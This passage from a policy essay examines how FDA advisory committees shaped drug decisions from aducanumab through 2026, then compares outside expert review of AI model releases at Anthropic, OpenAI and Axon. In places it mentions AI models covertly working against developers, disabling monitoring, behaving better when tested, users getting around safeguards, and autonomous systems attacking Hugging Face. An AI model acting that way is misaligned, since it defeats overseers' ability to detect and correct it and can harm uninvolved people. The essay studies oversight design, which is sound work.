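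Tofersen is an even closer comparison. It was another Biogen drug, its main trial had missed its clinical goal, and the company was relying on a marker. This time the FDA asked separately about the clinical evidence and the marker. Most members did not find the clinical data convincing, but all nine accepted the marker as reasonably likely to predict a benefit. A neurology panel could therefore reject a drug's clinical evidence and still support accelerated approval. The FDA could have asked the aducanumab committee the same question about plaque in 2020 with little extra work. That committee might have answered differently, since years of failed amyloid drugs had given researchers much more reason to doubt plaque as a marker.

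The votes on lecanemab and donanemab were easier than the vote on aducanumab. Neither drug had a second large trial of the same design that had failed, and the FDA asked about patients' outcomes, not plaque. The FDA had held no committee meeting before it gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, so it again relied on plaque as a surrogate without first asking its outside advisers about it.

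### Whether committees should vote

By 2024 the FDA, under Robert Califf, was considering whether its advisory committees should vote less often. Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, saw voting largely as a way to draw out members' thinking, according to Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*. He said the FDA was not pushing its review divisions towards either votes or discussion-only meetings, as long as staff got the advice they needed.

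Committee members mostly wanted to keep voting. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes interviews with 30 current and former members between January and July 2024, of whom 87% gave voting the highest score for importance. It also cites a 3D Communications survey of more than 400 members, 95% of whom wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products. Both figures come from people who naturally want their advice to count.

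The aducanumab meeting partly supports both sides. Members said more about plaque in discussion than in their vote on the drug's biological effect, which supports Stein's view of votes as a way to get people to explain themselves. But the ten votes against relying on EMERGE gave the public a result that FDA officials had to acknowledge when they approved the drug.

The federation recommended that the FDA keep votes and specify when committees should hold them. This would make it harder for the agency to avoid a vote it expected to lose. For aducanumab, a rule about which questions the FDA must ask the committee would have been more useful than one about voting.

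### The decline of drug meetings in 2025

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the argument shifted from whether committees should vote to whether they should consider individual drugs. In September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from meetings on individual drugs because he didn't think they were needed, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He said the meetings were redundant and took a great deal of work for companies and the FDA. Committees would still advise on general questions, such as which outcomes to measure in trials for a particular disease.

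Tidmarsh argued that the FDA could provide similar openness by publishing the letters it sends companies to explain why it refused their products. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, replied that a letter explains a decision after the fact, whereas a committee can give advice beforehand. The letters also cover only refusals, so if the FDA had taken this approach in 2020, it would have had no letter to publish on aducanumab, which it approved.

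Tidmarsh's idea of general meetings had more merit. A meeting on plaque as a surrogate for all Alzheimer's drugs, held before the FDA had to decide on aducanumab, might have answered the question that the FDA never put to its committee. Members could have compared the antibodies without the pressure of a pending decision. They would still have needed a separate meeting to judge what ENGAGE meant for aducanumab.

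KFF Health News reported that the FDA held seven advisory committee meetings between Trump's return to office and late September 2025, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted seven in all of 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. Jefferies apparently used a narrower definition. The article attributed the "absolute chaos" of a cancer drug meeting in May partly to a hiring freeze, which had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise.

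Jefferies found that the FDA departed from its advisers in three of the seven cases, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. It approved the cancer drugs Zusduri and Blenrep after unfavourable votes and refused SI-6603, from the Japanese company Seikagaku, after a favourable one. The rise could easily be due to chance, since an underlying rate of 16% would still give about a 9% chance of three or more departures in seven. The Zusduri panel had split 5 to 4, so the FDA had considerable expert support for approving it. In July, a panel voted 10 to 1 that the evidence for Rexulti in post-traumatic stress disorder was insufficient, and the FDA refused that use in September. It then held no panel meeting on a drug application for nine months, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

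In April 2025 the FDA Commissioner, Marty Makary, also limited the role of drug company employees on advisory committees to reduce conflicts of interest. They could still attend meetings, but not as members. The aim was reasonable, although Michael Gold, the industry representative at the aducanumab meeting, had criticized the FDA's approach there.

Meanwhile, Makary convened "expert panels" whose members he picked himself. In July 2025, one discussed antidepressants during pregnancy and another hormone therapy for menopause. Makary had wanted to remove a prominent warning from hormone products, and KFF Health News reported that he had filled the hormone panel with people who agreed. Diana Zuckerman, who had spoken against aducanumab at the 2020 public hearing, said the organizers "didn’t want to hear from anyone who disagreed with them". The public could not study or comment on the panel's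 materials beforehand. In 2022, before joining the FDA, Makary had called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency approved Covid boosters for adolescents without consulting its vaccine committee.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, then chose their replacements. The FDA, by contrast, had approved aducanumab without replacing its committee, relying on an argument the members had not considered.

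### The return of the committees in 2026

The FDA's drug advisory committees resumed meeting on 30 April 2026, when the agency's cancer advisers considered two AstraZeneca applications. Vinay Prasad, who headed the biologics centre, was leaving the agency, and Makary resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas, the acting Commissioner, decided to restore routine use of the committees and ask them about controversial decisions made under Makary, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026). In June a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year, according to Alvarado's *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (2026).

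The July meeting on deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, raised several of the issues in the aducanumab case. Prasad had cancelled a panel on it in 2025, and the FDA had then refused the application. Its maker, Capricor, returned with results from a larger trial. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (Rao, 2026) reported that the company had changed the main outcome and the method of analysis after the last patient's final visit. When the FDA's reviewers used an earlier version of the analysis plan, the result was not statistically significant. They also worried that side effects had revealed who was getting the treatment.

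In 2020 the Office of Neuroscience had defended Biogen's late analyses, but this time the FDA publicly challenged the company's changes. It also asked the panel directly whether the trial provided substantial evidence. The panel voted 9 to 3 that it did not, and members called the data fragile because the result depended on a few patients. Rao thought it "draconian" to go back to the earlier plan for such a rare and serious disease. That objection has some merit if the changes were scientifically sensible, but a company that makes them after the last visit can hardly show that the results did not influence them. According to PharmaNow, Capricor later submitted longer-term data and further analyses, and the FDA extended its review. The agency was again considering material that its advisers had not seen when they voted.

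The next day the same committee considered RP1, a treatment for advanced melanoma that the FDA had refused twice. Rao reported that its maker, Replimune, was seeking accelerated approval based on a trial without a comparison group. Members voted 10 to 3 that RP1's benefits outweighed its risks when patients took it with the cancer drug nivolumab, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Advisory Committee Backs RP1/Nivolumab for Advanced Melanoma* (2026). Within two days, the committee had supported one of the FDA's earlier refusals and questioned another, which is at least some evidence that the agency had not arranged the meetings to get a particular answer.

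A panel on peptides earlier that month gave more cause for concern. The FDA was considering whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs that are popular with Kennedy's followers. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported that the panel included promoters of the drugs, and BioCentury counted seven members with ties to peptide businesses. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence of benefit or safety. The FDA had recused David Knopman from the aducanumab panel, but it evidently did not exclude everyone with a stake in peptides, so the narrow vote is weak evidence of what independent experts would have advised.

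Some committees were also short of permanent members. BioSpace reported that the committee that considered deramiocel and RP1 had only four permanent members shortly before the meetings, and that the FDA did not have to name the full panels until two days beforehand. Temporary members have less experience of how the FDA has treated similar cases. On 30 September the FDA (2026) called its committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for scientific members and consumer representatives. A year earlier, the head of its drug centre had called meetings on individual drugs unnecessary.

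Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and the administration named Sara Brenner acting Commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Brenner could continue Diamantas's policy or drop it, because the FDA still decides for itself which drugs to take to a committee.

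## Expert panels in decisions to release AI systems

The FDA decides whether a drug goes on sale, but a company does not need permission from any agency in the United States or the European Union to release a new general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots. The developer decides, and the influence of outside experts depends mostly on what the developer has agreed to.

### Who decides today

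The EU's AI Act (2024) provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. The panel does not approve releases, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert. But the panel can raise concerns unprompted, whereas an FDA advisory committee normally votes only on the agency's questions.

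In the United States, outside evaluators work under agreements with the developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR receives no payment for the work and takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

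Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review. Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

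Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from an independent assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

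METR was also able to publish its disagreement with Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Massie's review of aducanumab was only an appendix, but it included his analyses, so the committee could judge them.

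OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside assessors. The table shows what each will do. It is based on OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

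| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
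| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These terms are looser in some ways than those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which assessors needed the company's written approval to publish. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted a safety researcher, Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded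 assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

None of these evaluators votes on whether to release a model. Their work is closer to that of an FDA reviewer like Massie than to an advisory committee's. The two companies have started to give outside reviewers access but have not set up a public committee to hear their findings.

OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to this committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. The committee's members are directors rather than outside advisers, but they can see evidence that the public can't.

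### Proposals for an FDA for AI

People proposed an FDA for AI well before the current models existed. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a federal agency whose approval companies would need before selling certain algorithms. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like safety review to a US Senate subcommittee. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported licences for the most capable models.

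Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They thought a simple copy of this system would fit advanced AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable odds on some of the harms, risks can spread beyond the original user, and many companies may be involved in building and deploying one system. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

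An expert panel is much easier to copy than the licensing system Carpenter and Ezell were writing about, and a developer could set one up next month without any new law. But much of an FDA committee's influence comes from the system around it. The FDA has to make a decision under a legal standard, and it publishes many of its reasons. It could not approve aducanumab without some public account of why ten negative votes had not settled the matter. A developer without these duties can ignore an unwelcome vote unless the panel's members can impose consequences for doing so.

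### The Axon ethics board

Members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned in 2022. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had set up the board in 2018 with outside experts on technology, policing and civil liberties. The board could only advise. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

Axon also wanted to put Tasers on drones, and it consulted the board about a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Members knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls it would need and started work on a public report.

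On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing remotely operated Taser drones that schools and other places could install to stop mass shootings. The board had not reviewed this use. Within four days, Axon had paused the project and nine board members had resigned, including the law professors Barry Friedman, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron. In their resignation statement, the nine wrote that members had pleaded with Axon to hold back the announcement.

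Only eight members had voted against the police trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not done so. That person presumably left because of what the company did after the vote, not because it had rejected their advice on the trial. Perlmutter had resigned from the FDA's committee for a similar reason.

Smith said he had meant to start a public conversation, and regretted that members had left before the company could answer their technical questions. Early disclosure does give the public a chance to object before a product exists, but he could have started that conversation with the board, which was already writing a report for the public. By announcing that development had begun, he also made it look as if the main decision had been made.

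Axon's conduct is harder to defend than the FDA's in one respect. The FDA could say that its advisers had never rejected the argument for approval based on plaque reduction, whereas Axon's advisers had rejected a narrow use of armed drones and the company responded with plans for a much broader one. A board that opposed a few armed police drones would probably not have accepted them in schools.

Unlike the FDA, Axon backed down. The mass resignation probably contributed, although others had also widely criticized the plan. Pausing was easy because Axon had no finished product to withdraw, and the company depends on the goodwill of police departments and city governments. The FDA had already legally approved the drug, and patients were waiting for it. The FDA's three resignations over four days were also easier to absorb than Axon's nine at once.

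The board's influence did not last. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in 2023 bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones that police and military teams fly indoors. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The board's 2019 advice was partly about the technology's errors, so improvements could justify revisiting that advice. But Friedman told the Associated Press he was concerned that the company was proceeding without enough public debate and expert vetting.

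### Questions, dissent and changed plans

In both cases, the organization seeking advice controlled what its advisers considered. The FDA told its committee to judge EMERGE without regard for ENGAGE, and did not ask it to vote on plaque. Axon asked its board a fairly clear question about a police trial, but the board's answer did not cover schools. Neutral wording would have helped the FDA's committee, but Axon's board needed the power to take up a subject the company had not brought to it.

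OpenAI has also taken the lead in setting the questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. METR has more freedom, but within a training run agreed with OpenAI. These are sensible subjects, and a developer knows better than outsiders where its evidence is. But, as with the FDA's four votes, an assessor could answer each question without anyone asking whether the evidence as a whole supports release.

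A simple remedy is to let the panel add questions and to require one on the actual decision. Panels may then stray into matters they know little about, such as a company's commercial strategy. That seems a smaller risk than experts noticing a serious problem and being unable to vote on it.

Panels also need to hear from staff who disagree with their managers. The aducanumab committee at least had Massie's written review. The Axon case offers little evidence about this, because the public dispute was between the company and its ethics board.

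OpenAI's rules could make this kind of dissent hard to publish. Apollo can speak freely with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under a similar rule at the FDA, the committee might have learned of Massie's objections only if the agency confirmed them or the committee redid his analysis.

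OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, and Apollo can disclose that the company has refused to confirm something. But an employee who thinks managers are understating a risk may not want them to know about the conversation. Anthropic has instead encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues in its risk team, according to IT之家. A panel could also invite any technical reviewer who disagrees with the company's conclusion to submit a signed statement, and hear from that person directly.

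In both the aducanumab and Axon cases, the most useful rule would have been to send any decision made on new grounds back to the panel. The FDA would have had to ask its committee about plaque, and Axon its board about schools. Nobody would need to know in advance which argument would matter to apply the rule.

AI developers change their grounds for release. A company may first argue that a model is too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon. If tests leave this in doubt, it may instead argue that the model is safe to release because its safeguards will block dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both began relying on the second argument for new models in 2025. Experts who had advised only on what a model could do would not have advised on how easily users could get around its safeguards.

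METR (2026) did something similar on its own initiative in May 2026, when it published both its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report and an updated one that anticipated the company's revisions. It promised a further review if the final public version contained other changes that materially affected its opinions. A developer's rule would need to be similarly limited to important changes, because companies adjust their models too often to consult a panel every time. A new reason for release, a much wider group of users or the removal of a major safeguard would be reasonable grounds for consulting the panel.

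Publishing reasons is the easiest of these duties to adopt. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. It asked outside experts to review its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Publishing the reasons for a whole release decision would be harder, because some of them may be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers.

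The decision-maker should have to explain how they used the panel as well as the scientific case for the decision, since FDA officials defended the aducanumab approval without saying why they had not reconvened the committee.

### Veto, follow or explain, or advice alone

A veto would matter most when a mistake could cause severe, irreversible harm. Developers profit from a release and bear only part of the harm it causes, so there is a good argument for giving the final decision to people who do not profit. A veto also stops a company from treating consultation as a formality. Axon could not have begun even the police trial if the 8 to 4 vote had been binding.

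A binding vote would not necessarily have stopped what Axon did next, because the board had voted on a different use. Similarly, a binding vote on EMERGE would have ruled out only traditional approval of aducanumab, which the FDA abandoned anyway in favor of accelerated approval. A veto works only if it applies to the release itself, whatever the developer's argument for releasing the system.

The most serious objection to giving a panel a veto is that companies and governments would have a much stronger reason to choose sympathetic members and narrow the questions. The FDA's peptide panel in 2026 included people with ties to the industry even though its votes were only advisory. A panel with a veto could also block a useful system without having to answer for the consequences. Allowing appeals to a court or regulator would solve part of this problem, but the panel would then no longer have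 the last word.

Under a follow-or-explain rule, the developer still makes the decision but must either accept the advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it. British companies have worked under a similar principle, "comply or explain", since the 1990s. The rule makes it clear who is responsible and allows for the possibility that the panel is wrong. It need not create much work, since developers would have to explain themselves after one or two votes in ten if they departed from advice about as often as the FDA does.

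The weakness of the follow-or-explain rule is that an explanation can be easy to write. The FDA could have said it had followed the committee's advice on the trials and approved aducanumab for another reason. Axon could have pointed to the Uvalde shooting as a new circumstance. The rule would therefore have changed little in either case unless the organization also had to show the panel its explanation and publish the panel's reply before acting.

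With that addition, it seems the best of the three designs for most releases. The FDA would have needed a second meeting, or at least written answers from the committee, and could still have approved the drug. Axon would have received its board's objections before announcing anything. The delay might be a few weeks, which is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but a modest one if the company has changed its main argument that a system is safe.

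Purely advisory panels already exist and need no new law. Experts may speak more frankly when the decision isn't theirs, and the developer can't shift responsibility to them if something goes wrong. Advisory panels sometimes have considerable influence. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for years after its advisory board opposed it, and METR's published disagreement gives investors, journalists and legislators something to question Anthropic about.

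Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. This seriously weakens Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, because a bank cannot dismiss government examiners. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. A company can gain public trust by having an evaluator even if it ignores the evaluator's advice.

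This objection is a stronger argument against relying only on advisers than against having them. METR can't stop a release, but it can publish, and people would notice if Anthropic withdrew METR's access. The nine Axon members had no more formal power than METR does. But a check that works mainly by embarrassing a company is weaker once the public stops paying attention, as Axon's later return to face recognition suggests.

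### Where drugs and AI differ

The aducanumab committee could compare Biogen's evidence with a legal standard that the FDA had spent decades interpreting, but AI evaluators have no such standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing evidence before anyone tries to audit compliance. Cotra works with METR but was giving her own views.

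Without a standard, a panel's vote would depend partly on how much risk each expert considers acceptable. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 tests and it never tries to disable its monitoring. The true rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people used the model for a million similar tasks a day, it could make up to about 3,000 attempts daily. This limit is valid only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it recognizes a test. One expert might find the result reassuring and another alarming, and they would have no shared rule for deciding how to vote.

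A panel could still give useful advice by saying what evidence would change its mind, but it would often have to rely on an indirect measure, as the FDA did with amyloid plaque.

AI releases also move faster than drug reviews. The FDA took seven months to approve aducanumab after the committee met. METR said in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before release (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). Apollo's current pilot will last four months, and a developer may have replaced some of the models before its results are out.

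Convening a full panel for every new version would be impractical. Panels could instead advise beforehand on the tests a developer uses and the results that should delay a release, then meet again only when a model fails a test or the developer wants to change the rules. This approach resembles the general meetings that George Tidmarsh proposed for the FDA. It would work less well for a model with an ability that nobody had thought to test.

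Drug companies, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence on their products, but the FDA can refuse approval until they hand over the data. Massie could rerun Biogen's analyses because he had the results for individual patients. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what the company refused. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding. A panel in that position should be able to answer "not enough evidence", and the developer should not be able to count this as approval.

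Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Advisers on aducanumab could draw on decades of experience with clinical trials, but the researchers who best understand advanced AI models often work for the companies that build them or know people who do. Strict conflict-of-interest rules might therefore exclude many of the most knowledgeable candidates, as they excluded Knopman.

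Patients could discuss aducanumab's risks with a doctor and refuse it, but an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it. For example, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and Axon's drones would have flown over children who had no say. Enthusiastic users can describe how a system benefits them, but they can't accept its risks on behalf of everyone else. A panel on AI would need members who represent those other people, and it is not obvious who should choose them.

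The FDA could have withdrawn aducanumab if a later trial had failed. A developer can similarly switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. But it can't recall a model like gpt-oss once people have downloaded the weights, so a panel's advice on such a release is of little use unless it comes before the release.
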